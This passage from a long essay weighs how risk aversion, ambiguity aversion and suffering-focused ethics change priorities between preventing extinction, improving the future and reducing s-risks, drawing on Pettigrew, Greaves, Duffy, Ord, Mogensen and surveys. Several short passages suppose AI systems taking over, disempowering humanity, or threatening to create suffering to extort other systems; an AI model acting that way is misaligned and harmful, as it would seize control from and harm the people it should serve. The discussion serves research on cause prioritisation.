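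Their objection is easier to explain if their risk function isn't a power of p. With 2p³ − 3p² + 2p, the earlier example for people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets, the Fund's gain from happiness stays about 100 times its loss from misery. Someone with this function could refuse many ordinary gambles and still want humanity to survive.

### Reducing misery without hastening extinction

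Even someone who accepts a suitable risk function and Pettigrew's estimates can reject the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor who fears a long miserable future can work against the causes of that future, including permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If the risk of misery falls by a given amount, it is better for that probability to go to the happy and middling futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

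The Foundation lowers the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A third charity might move that much probability from the miserable future to the middling one, without making the long happy future any less likely. With k = 1.5, it would need to move only about 60% as much to match the Foundation's gain in REU.

In the running example, suppose the dystopia is worth −8 and the donor uses the risk function p². Raising the chance of extinction from 20% to 29%, and lowering the other three chances in proportion, increases REU by 0.0041. Moving about 0.026 of a percentage point from the dystopia to the ordinary future, which removes about a fortieth of the risk of dystopia, increases REU by the same amount. The two changes are therefore equally good by REU.

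One of Pettigrew's checks supports improving the future directly. He supposes that both charities also spend money on improving the future if humanity survives, so that, relative to the middling future, the long happy one becomes twice as likely and the long miserable one n times less likely. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly overtakes the Foundation as n rises. With k = 1.7, it does so only when n is nearly 5, and with k = 2 the Foundation still ranks higher when n is 9. A very cautious donor may therefore need a large reduction in the risk of misery before preventing extinction becomes worthwhile.

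A defender of the Foundation could say that totalitarianism and cruelty might return at any time in a billion years, whereas extinction ends the risk permanently. That may make direct work harder, but trying to end humanity could also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that a peaceful, voluntary extinction is possible, because everyone would have to stop having children. More violent routes, such as war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in a worse world. For example, AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

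Survival would also give people time to learn more about the future and to prevent dystopias elsewhere. But REU can count against waiting even when waiting might let people stop a gamble they consider too risky. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and another planet both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each. Under p², this gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so a risk-averse person prefers extinction, which is worth 0. If humanity waits before ending itself, there is an even chance that technology will allow it to end civilisation on the other planet too. Yet waiting is worth −15.5, compared with −2 for immediate extinction on Earth.

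Waiting does worse because it halves the chance of a utopia on the other planet, from 70% to 35%, as well as the chance of a dystopia. A resolute chooser could plan to wait and never use the technology, which would also score −2. The puzzle therefore gives no reason to hurry towards extinction. It does illustrate how avoiding risk differs from avoiding suffering, since someone who cared only about preventing suffering would want the power to reach the other planet.

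Advanced AI could cause human extinction, but it could also help a small group hold power permanently over billions of miserable people. A risk-averse person would find AI work that lowers both risks attractive. But risk aversion can count against a project that prevents extinction only by making such a dictatorship more likely, and work on preventing the dictatorship may be better. Hutchinson (2026) observes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that longtermists now seem more concerned than they used to be about risks from AI other than extinction. She suggests that greater optimism about making AI safe, the speed of AI progress and worries about US governance may explain the change. Risk aversion could also support the change, since it favours preventing the worst outcome, which need not be extinction.

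## What if the fear is that one's own work will achieve nothing?

Fear of a terrible future gives a person a reason to work on AI safety, but fear of wasting their career gives them a reason to do something else, because one researcher's work will probably make no difference to whether humanity survives. The second fear can also be called risk aversion, but it concerns what a person adds to the world rather than how the world turns out. Greaves and colleagues call it "difference-making risk aversion".

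They give the example of Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. She believes that preventing extinction does the most good in expectation, but the chance that her donation would prevent it may be only one in a trillion trillion. Anecdotally, many people in her position choose global health and say that trying to prevent extinction is too risky. That explanation makes sense only if they mean the risk of achieving nothing, because giving to global health leaves the risk of extinction unchanged.

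### Two projects with the same expected value

Suppose one project adds one unit of good for certain, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of adding a million units. The second project could try to save humanity from extinction or to turn an ordinary future into a great one. Assume that success at either is worth a million units, and that the initial chances are 80% for survival and 5% for a great future. The table applies the risk function p² first to the state of the world and then to the donor's own contribution.

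| Project | Expected gain | Gain with p² applied to the world | Gain with p² applied to one's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot at survival | 1 | 1.6 | 0.000001 |
| Long shot at a great future | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Someone who is cautious about the world prefers the survival work to the sure benefit, but someone who is cautious about their own contribution values both long shots a million times less than the sure benefit. They don't care whether the million units would come from escaping extinction or from reaching greatness, because either way they will almost certainly have added nothing.

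The two projects in the running example have much better odds, but this attitude still counts against them. If neither can do harm, the survival project has a 9% chance of adding 0.1 and the quality project has a 1% chance of adding 0.9. When a probability p is weighted as p², the projects are worth 0.00081 and 0.00009, compared with 0.009 for a sure benefit of the same expected value. The survival project is worth nine times as much as the quality project here only because it is nine times as likely to make a difference.

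A chance of doing harm makes a project much less attractive to a donor who applies p² to their own contribution. Suppose the long shot at survival has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, perhaps because safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems. The overall chance of survival still rises by one in a million, so a donor who applies p² to the world values the project at 1.6. A donor who applies p² to their own contribution values the project at about −4 and would rather do nothing.

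This attitude could rule out many ordinary good deeds. Suppose there is an even chance of a storm, and that driving a lorry full of malaria nets to a village would change the weather so that the storm comes if it otherwise wouldn't have, and doesn't come if it otherwise would have. The storm is no more likely than before, but the driver now has an even chance of causing it and an even chance of preventing it. Under p², that gamble is worth minus half the storm's damage, so the attitude implies that the driver should stay at home unless the nets do more good than that.

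### When everyone plays safe

A preference for sure contributions, like a low limit on the difference humanity makes, can violate stochastic dominance. Greaves and colleagues also show that this preference can leave a group worse off for certain.

In their example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. The safe way saves two people but does a little harm, say the equivalent of half a life. The risky way saves either four people or nobody, with equal chances, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Under p² the safe way is worth 1.5 and the risky way 1, so both choose the safe way and together they do 3 lives' worth of good. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four people.

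The same could happen with AI. Imagine a hundred donors and a hundred approaches to controlling advanced AI, exactly one of which would work. Preventing the catastrophe is worth 1,000 units, and each donor can either fund a different approach or do one unit of good for certain. Under p², a 1% chance of 1,000 units is worth 0.1, so every donor takes the sure unit and together they do 100 units of good. If they had all funded research, they would have been certain to fund the approach that works and do 1,000 units of good.

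Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences aren't truly benevolent. Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs and agree about the probabilities, so the problem must lie in their preferences. But people who care only about the total good can also make choices that together do less good. In another of the paper's cases, two people want to save as many lives as possible, but one is risk-averse about the total and the other is risk-neutral. Each has an option that she prefers whatever the other does, and together those options save fewer lives than the alternatives would, however a coin lands.

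The paper replies that those two could solve their problem by agreeing on a degree of risk aversion, whereas Rio and Renzo already have the same one. Rio and Renzo would instead have to care about what they achieve together. But then it is hard to see why they should stop at two people. Someone who cares about what everybody achieves together is very close to caring about how the world goes. Greaves and colleagues admit that the argument isn't conclusive. The objection from dominance is stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

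People who understand all this may still want to play safe, perhaps because they want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who has saved hundreds of children from malaria has clearly done something with her life, while someone who gave up a good salary to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. But the meaning was supposed to come from helping others, so it seems odd to find more of it in a choice that can be expected to help them less.

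Wanting to matter can also lead to strange hopes. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who could rescue six people if a landslide is severe but only two if it is mild. He hopes it is severe, even though fourteen people would then die instead of one. An AI safety researcher with the same attitude would hope AI is dangerous.

People can also fear that someone else's work will achieve nothing, though. Many people would be dismayed to see a foundation spend its whole budget on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never coming, even if they had no part in the decision. But their dismay is probably about the people the money could have helped instead, and a comparison of expected values already includes the benefits to those people.

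### Do unclear probabilities favour acting or holding back?

Donors can use trials to estimate roughly how many lives a malaria net saves, but no trial can measure how much a research grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Many people dislike unclear probabilities in themselves, which is called ambiguity aversion. If they can win $100 by drawing a ball of a given colour, they prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black, whichever colour wins.

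Buchak models it with a rule called α-maximin. In her beach example, where cold, warm and hot weather are worth 2, 3 and 6, suppose one forecast gives them chances of 10%, 30% and 60%, and another gives 30%, 50% and 20%. The trip has an expected utility of 4.7 on the optimistic forecast and 3.3 on the pessimistic one. The rule combines the two extremes:

Value = α × highest expected utility + (1 − α) × lowest expected utility

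Someone with an α of 0.5 is neutral about ambiguity, and a lower α means more aversion to it. With an α of 0.25, the trip is worth 3.65, less than the 4 it would be worth if one averaged the forecasts.

In Buchak's comparison of charities, existential insurance lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, for an expected gain of 1. If the reduction could be anything from zero to two points, the expected gain is between 0 and 2, which counts as only 0.5 when α is 0.25. A lottery ticket with equally unclear odds also counts as 0.5, so a programme that reliably adds 1 beats both.

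Someone can be averse to both risk and ambiguity. If p² represents the risk aversion, α is 0.25, and the disaster and the massively good event each have a 5% chance, the steady programme is worth 1.00, insurance 0.96 and the lottery ticket 0.06. Ambiguity aversion can cancel the whole advantage that risk aversion gave to preventing disaster, and both attitudes lower the value of work on making a great future more likely.

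These figures depend on knowing how likely the disaster is to begin with, and we don't know that for AI. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 10% and 50%, survival is worth 100, and a project would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is.

| | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% | Value with α at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without the project | 50 | 90 | 60 |
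| Expected value with the project | 55 | 91 | 64 |
| Difference the project makes | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Someone neutral about ambiguity values the project at 3, halfway between 1 and 5. Someone averse to ambiguity about the world values it at 4, because the project raises the value of the world from 60 to 64. Someone averse to ambiguity about their own contribution values it at 2.

So unclear probabilities can favour acting if one cares about the world and the work helps most when the danger is greatest. If the project instead removed five points from a 10% risk but only one point from a 50% risk, it would be worth 2 to both people. This could affect the choice between kinds of AI work. Some technical research might succeed only if AI is fairly easy to control, whereas an agreement to slow development might be most useful if control is very hard.

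Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that work on extinction risk makes the world's prospects more ambiguous rather than less. They also mention the objection that global health work has very unclear effects too, if we count its consequences for the distant future.

Ambiguity aversion about one's own contribution need not violate stochastic dominance, so the case against it is weaker than the case against difference-making risk aversion. But it can still leave a group worse off. Suppose one person bets on red and another on black, and a winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn or 10.5 with the unknown one. If each thinks her chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, and has an α of 0.25, both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, which saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, which would have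 saved 10.5.

### How existential-risk work ranks against other causes

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities estimated how much these attitudes change the ranking of real causes. To model aversion to bad worlds, she applied REU to eight possible states of the world, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether egg-laying hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

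She used two rules for aversion to making no difference, both of which credit a project only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One, DMREU, which she developed with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck, applies REU to the change the project causes. The other, weighted linear utility (WLU), gives bad results extra weight according to how bad they are, regardless of their rank. Another rule counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a difference, but penalizes ambiguity about the size of the reduction.

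Duffy compared malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns to free hens from cages and two ways of reducing the suffering of farmed shrimp with two types of existential-risk project. The "conservative" type is fairly likely to help. The "risky" type has a higher expected value, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She modelled two versions of each type, one with effects lasting roughly 100 to 1,000 years and the other with effects lasting roughly 10,000 to 100,000 years.

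The table shows some of her corrected results for moderate risk aversion and, where it applies, her higher level of ambiguity aversion. Scores are powers of ten per $1,000, so a score of 3 means 1,000 units of good and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. The units vary between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU with ambiguity aversion | DMREU | WLU | Risk reduction with ambiguity aversion |
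|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Risky, shorter | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.1 |
| Conservative, shorter | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.5 |
| Hen campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The long-lasting existential-risk projects rank first and second by both expected value and REU. But the risky project's lead over hen campaigns falls from about 80-fold under expected value to about 16-fold under REU, because hens probably already suffer so much that avoiding the worst states means helping them too. Aversion to bad worlds favours preventing whatever makes the worst worlds so bad, which is not necessarily extinction.

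With ambiguity aversion, the conservative long-lasting project ranks first and both risky projects do more harm than good. Under DMREU and WLU, all four existential-risk projects rank last and are worse than doing nothing. This result doesn't require much caution. Rethink Priorities reports that all four are worse than doing nothing under DMREU for anyone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving ten for certain. A risk-neutral person would need 1%, and a risk function of about p^1.3 gives 3%.

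In November 2023 Duffy corrected an error about how many shrimp die shortly before slaughter. The correction raised the estimated benefit of stunning shrimp from the equivalent of about 30 years of healthy human life per $1,000 to about 38. She also updated the figure for the worldwide burden of malaria, but this had no noticeable effect. Neither change concerned existential-risk work. Rethink Priorities then planned to use REU and WLU alongside expected value in its own decisions, and it later included difference-making risk aversion in a tool for building donation portfolios.

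Many of the study's inputs are guesses, as Duffy acknowledges, and it models existential-risk work in general rather than any particular AI project. None of its eight states is an exceptionally good future, so it can't compare work to ensure survival with work to improve the quality of the future. Crediting a project only when it prevents a catastrophe by itself also gives projects too little credit if success requires many contributions, each necessary. Duffy allows that the right model may lie somewhere in between.

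*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes the study, makes the more specific criticism that work to prevent extinction may have little lasting value because another catastrophe could follow, whereas the arrival of very capable AI might permanently set the world's values. Influencing those values could then have a far more lasting effect than the projects in the study.

Longer-lasting effects would improve the project's expected value, but wouldn't necessarily make it a better choice for donors who fear doing harm. Under DMREU, the risky project scores −3.3 if its effects are shorter and −5.3 if they are long-lasting, because the harm from a backfire lasts longer too. These donors would need to find AI work that is very unlikely to backfire, and the chance would have to be even lower if the effects were permanent.

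## Does suffering count for more than happiness, and which AI outcomes would that put first?

Some people give harm so much extra weight that they think a world certain to contain a million blissful lives and one life of constant torture would be better not created. Risk aversion can't explain that judgement, because no risk is involved. The judgement is about how good the world is, so in the running example it would change the values of the outcomes but not the rule for combining them. Views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness are called suffering-focused.

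### How much happiness can make up for

Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), traces the idea mainly to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with that of the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart named this "negative utilitarianism" and objected that anyone who took it literally would destroy the world to end its suffering. Popper replied that he meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

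Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering. People who hold a lexical view also count happiness, but only to choose between outcomes with equal suffering, so no amount of it makes up for the slightest pain. On a lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not suffering beyond a certain point. People who hold a weighted view multiply suffering by a fixed number, such as 4 or 10, before weighing it against happiness. The asymmetry about creating lives is the view that creating someone who will be miserable is bad, but creating someone who will be happy is neutral.

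The table shows how three additions to a world rate under each view, assuming that a tortured life is less than 100,000 times as bad as a happy life is good.

| View | A million happy lives | The same, but one person pricks a thumb | The same, plus one tortured life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Better | Better | Better |
| Tenfold weight on suffering | Better | Better | Better |
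| Lexical threshold | Better | Better | Worse |
| Lexical | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Neutral | Worse | Worse |
| Asymmetry about creating lives | Neutral | Neutral | Worse |

People can also put suffering first in practice without holding any of these views. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* suggests that suffering is easier to prevent than happiness is to create, partly because people who are already well off tend to get used to improvements. Ord thinks this is the best way to make sense of negative utilitarian intuitions, and that almost all classical utilitarians would agree that relieving suffering is often more effective than creating happiness.

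### Would everyone be worse off?

Ord argues against the strict view by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss. Someone with a lexical view would prevent it, but would also cause it to spare one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn.

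The threshold view avoids both results, but Ord argues that it needs a strange jump somewhere. There could be a thousand levels of pain between agony and a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is at most ten times as bad as the one below, agony is at most 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick. That number is finite, so enough happiness could outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold must say that one barely noticeable step makes pain infinitely worse, that adding one more pinprick does, or that there is some small amount of value that no amount of extra happiness could add.

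A defender of a threshold view could place the threshold where pain becomes unbearable. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023) includes an essay on possible views about lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering. Unbearable pain does seem different in kind, but two almost identical pains would still fall on either side of the threshold, and people with this view would have to accept any number of the milder pains to prevent one of the worse.

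Ord's main objection applies to weighted views too. Suppose everyone would accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on the person's own wellbeing. Each person would gain 5 units overall. But with a tenfold weight on suffering, each trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, so it would be wrong to let people make it. A weighted view can't avoid this by measuring the units by their moral importance, because a unit of suffering would then matter as much as a unit of happiness by definition.

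Ord's example is a serious problem for anyone who gives suffering extra weight within a single life. It is less serious if people may make their own trade-offs and the extra weight applies only to lives that are bad overall. Popper said that pleasure can't outweigh pain, and especially that one person's pleasure can't outweigh another's pain. The victims of an AI dystopia would get nothing in return for their suffering, so Ord's example doesn't count against giving it extra weight.

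Suffering-focused writers have also criticized Ord's essay as a whole. Knutsson (2016) says that it makes strong claims without enough caveats or references to publications that dispute them. Classical utilitarians also face a version of the old objection about destroying the world, since their view would require killing everyone if much happier beings were sure to replace them. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that Gustafsson, another critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism.

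### How ordinary beliefs lead to a threshold

The threshold view also follows from beliefs that many people find plausible. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, proves this without claiming that anyone should accept the view. His argument has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many happy lives one adds to a world, and however happy they are, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the overall change for the worse. This holds even if those lives are only just not worth living.

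He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k slightly bad ones, and 10 billion would be no worse than 10 billion × k slightly bad ones. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

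Now take any world X and add any group of happy lives Y. By the second premise, there is some number n of slightly bad lives that would make the whole addition a change for the worse. Replacing those n lives with one tortured life makes things worse still. With ">" meaning "is better than", the argument is:

X > X + Y + n slightly bad lives > X + Y + one tortured life

So no number of happy lives can make up for one tortured life.

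Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable doesn't help much. The conclusion then applies to a larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so ten billion would be only one in 10¹⁸ of them. Letting unaffected people matter is no more attractive, because whether to have a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

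Someone who wants to avoid the conclusion therefore has to reject one of the main premises. They could accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture, or say that some lives are so good, perhaps because of their meaning or autonomy, that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen points out that this second premise may already determine whether the world is good overall, because most animals are like ants and fish, whose lives may be close to neutral. It would matter even more if AI led to enormous numbers of simple digital minds.

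Mogensen is also sceptical of the stories people use to support a threshold directly. In Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a joyful city depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they find out. He thinks readers sympathise with them because the city is using the child. He then imagines a child in a distant country whose suffering does nothing for the city, but whose rescue would destroy the city. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child to suffer.

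He thinks the threshold view's most serious problem is that it seems to support extinction, since future generations will almost certainly include some tortured lives. One could reply by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it, or by arguing that some reasons to preserve humanity don't depend on which population is best. The first reply is weaker if advanced technology could produce worse pain than any animal can feel.

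### Is pain easier to produce than pleasure?

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman considers computer hardware designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible per unit of energy. A civilisation that spent even a modest share of its resources on either would create far more pleasure or pain than all the animals on Earth experience.

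Shulman sees no reason to expect hardware built to produce pleasure to need more or fewer resources than hardware built to produce pain. In animals, the worst pains may well exceed the best pleasures, because a fatal injury reduces an animal's expected offspring by more than a single mating increases them. Engineers designing artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that pattern. Shulman concludes that classical utilitarians should think well of space settlement as long as it would produce moderately more of the pleasure hardware than of the pain hardware, and weak benevolence might be enough to ensure that.

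Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He suggests that asking which takes less energy to produce is a bit like asking whether a unit of fear takes less than a unit of pride. He adds that even if hardware produced equal amounts of pleasure and pain per unit of energy, the two might not be equally intense, since the pleasure could be spread across many mild experiences. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection"*, there may be no pleasure that matches the worst pain, because on some Epicurean views pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent.

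Shulman's argument does weaken the case for assuming that future suffering will be more intense than future happiness just because this is true of animals today. It doesn't show that equal amounts matter equally, and he accepts that some people will care more about pain. (He suspects they would care less about the difference if they had experienced extreme pleasure.)

### What surveys find

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues report nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world in which some people constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the others feel as if they are being tortured. Participants said on average that about 75% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or three happy people for each unhappy one. They gave almost the same answer when asked what share of each person's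 life would have to be happy, so they don't seem to draw Popper's distinction between trade-offs within a life and trade-offs between people.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so another experiment, with 278 participants, used mild happy and unhappy feelings that were described as equally intense. Participants were told that everyone in the imagined world would consider an hour of one followed by an hour of the other exactly neutral. The average participant still wanted about 62% of people to be happy, or roughly 1.6 happy people for each unhappy person. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, as classical utilitarians would.

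A third experiment shows why these ratios should not be read as the weight people place on suffering. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 for the worst possible suffering to +100 for the greatest possible bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column of the table gives the weight on suffering that would make each average answer the break-even point if people simply added up the scores.

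| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Implied weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 0.05 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 160 |

No one could hold all four weights at once. Even with a tenfold weight on suffering, the total would be positive if one person in ten were in bliss and the rest were very slightly unhappy. Yet participants wanted a clear majority to be happy. They may have been thinking more about what makes a society decent than about how to add up feelings.

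The experiments on creating people found no asymmetry. When 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives, they rated an extremely happy addition 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one 3.08 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, so the two ratings were about equally far from 4. A follow-up with 369 participants found the same symmetry for an empty world and for one with ten billion people. So most people don't seem to think that creating happy lives is neutral.

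The asymmetry came back with larger numbers. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the populations grew. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that representative governments would therefore put preventing vast misery ahead of creating vast happiness. It cites a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues in which 172 people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. It also cites Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) for the point that if happiness has diminishing returns and suffering doesn't, the asymmetry becomes extremely strong on an astronomical scale.

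The survey only weakly supports such a priority. None of its populations were astronomically large, as the Center acknowledges, and several participants said they were worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. In another experiment, participants compared a world of 1,000 people in the worst possible misery with a world that had the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more in almost equal misery. They tended to prefer the larger world because its people were less miserable on average, a preference that suffering-focused philosophers would reject.

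Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the research but says that giving extra weight to suffering seems to contradict the symmetry in people's views about new people. In The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, he expects views about symmetry to depend strongly on which populations people are choosing between. The safest conclusion is that many people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but few consider suffering alone.

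### When does extra weight turn against survival?

In the example with a dystopia, a project lowers the chance of extinction by nine percentage points but raises the chance of dystopia from 1% to 1.11%. Even a risk-neutral person should oppose it if the dystopia is more than 12.4 times as bad as the great future is good. Suppose the dystopia would contain as much suffering as the great future would contain happiness, which fits Shulman's assumption of symmetry. Then anyone who gives suffering more than 12.4 times as much weight as happiness should think the project does harm.

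The break-even weight of 12.4 depends on invented probabilities. If the dystopia had a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, with the difference going to the ordinary future, the weight would be about 125. If it had a 5% chance, the weight would be 2.4.

The calculation also applies the weight only to the dystopia, as though the other futures contained no suffering. Suppose the ordinary future's value of 0.1 is 0.12 of happiness minus 0.02 of suffering. The ordinary future is then worth nothing if suffering counts 6 times as much as happiness, and the project stops being worthwhile at a weight of 5.6. A little suffering in ordinary futures matters as much as a great deal in the dystopia because ordinary futures are so much more likely.

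People do defend weights close to these thresholds. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. The table uses the earlier, simpler case in which only the dystopia contains suffering. Its last column shows how much of the dystopia's 1% risk a different project would have to move to the ordinary future to do as much good.

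| Weight on suffering | Gain from preventing extinction | Equivalent cut in the risk of dystopia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0128 | More than the whole risk |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 23% of the risk |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 2.7% of the risk |
| 20 | −0.0086 | None needed |

So a tenfold weight doesn't make survival bad here, but it removes nearly four-fifths of the gain from preventing extinction.

MacAskill nevertheless suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain. One reason is that he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. Likewise, in the running example with a tenfold weight, replacing the dystopia with an ordinary future would gain 0.101, while turning every ordinary future into a great one would gain 0.666. His other reason is that vast suffering is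 hard to prevent. But if ordinary futures contain much suffering, improving them partly means reducing it, so the two priorities overlap.

Lexical and threshold views can't be captured by giving suffering a finite weight. If the dystopia contains suffering beyond the threshold, any increase in its probability seems to count against the project, however good the great future is. Mogensen mentions the objection that lexical views become absurd when extended to uncertain choices. For example, someone with such a view might have to give up a near-certain utopia to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of one tortured life.

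The asymmetry about creating lives has a less extreme effect. The project still saves everyone alive today from being killed, but the happy people who would be born later don't count in its favour. One has to weigh the lives it saves against an extra 0.11 percentage points of risk that billions of people will be born into misery. Caviola and colleagues report that some philosophers think the asymmetry favours extinction and that others dispute this.

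### Which AI outcomes come first?

People who give suffering a lot of weight worry most about "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill counts these as problems of Flourishing, because they concern how good the future is if civilisation survives.

Digital minds are one possible source of suffering. If AI systems can suffer, companies could run huge numbers of them in bad conditions without anyone intending cruelty, much as farms now do with chickens. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, says on its *About us* page that its main ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including potential suffering in artificial minds.

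Conflict between AI systems could also cause suffering, because a system seeking resources could threaten to create it unless others give way. A commenter on Shulman's post pointed out that such threats work only against someone who cares about suffering, so worlds with powerful benevolent groups might contain more happiness and more torment, both created deliberately. Another commenter asked whether threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Even if they are equally common, promises seem less worrying because keeping them does no harm.

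A regime that uses AI to stay in power permanently could also be cruel throughout its rule. Its victims might be humans, digital minds or both, and later generations might be unable to overthrow it.

All three outcomes could happen without human extinction, and digital suffering and conflict could also happen after it. An asteroid that killed everyone would prevent all three on Earth, but an AI system that killed everyone could then create suffering minds or fight other AI systems. Suppose mass suffering follows in 1% of futures where humans stay in control and in 2% of futures where AI takes over. Moving ten percentage points of probability from AI takeover to human control would then lower the risk of mass suffering by 0.1 percentage points, while moving ten points from extinction by asteroid to human control would raise it by 0.1 points.

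For someone who puts suffering first, the case for preventing an AI takeover depends on whether AI systems would treat other minds worse than humans would, which nobody knows. Humans include people who care about suffering, but also sadists and tyrants. A takeover that risk-neutral people value at zero could be much worse than zero if the AI's projects involved suffering, but it could be better than a cruel human regime if they didn't.

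### Can anyone reduce these risks?

The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its website lists research agendas on "model personas" and "safe Pareto improvements". A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that is sure to leave none of them worse off than without it. For example, two AI systems might agree that if negotiations fail, they will simulate a fight and accept the result. The loser would give up the same resources as in a real fight, but neither side would suffer the damage.

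The field of s-risk reduction is small. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget target. That suggests the work is neglected, but MacAskill reports that many people who work on s-risks call themselves "clueless" because it is so hard to find ways to reduce them. This is hard partly because sensible measures can backfire. Teaching AI systems to care about suffering may make them kinder, but it also lets extortionists pressure them by threatening to cause suffering. Training them to ignore threats might protect them from extortion but make them indifferent to real victims.

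The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* sets out an agenda called "strategic readiness" for studying when and how interventions reliably reduce s-risk. The Center also planned to run experiments with language models and build closer relations with AI companies and government safety institutes, since many promising technical measures would have to go through them.

How much these doubts matter depends on the weight someone gives to suffering. At a weight of 4, a project in the table above would have to remove 23% of the risk of dystopia to match the extinction project, which would be hard when researchers aren't sure which measures help. At a weight of 10, removing 2.7% would be enough. Some measures also appeal to people who weigh suffering very differently. MacAskill's list of promising work on Flourishing includes preventing small groups from concentrating power and deciding what rights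 digital beings should have, and both could make a cruel future less likely without making extinction more likely.

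## Do worries about fanaticism favour preventing catastrophe?

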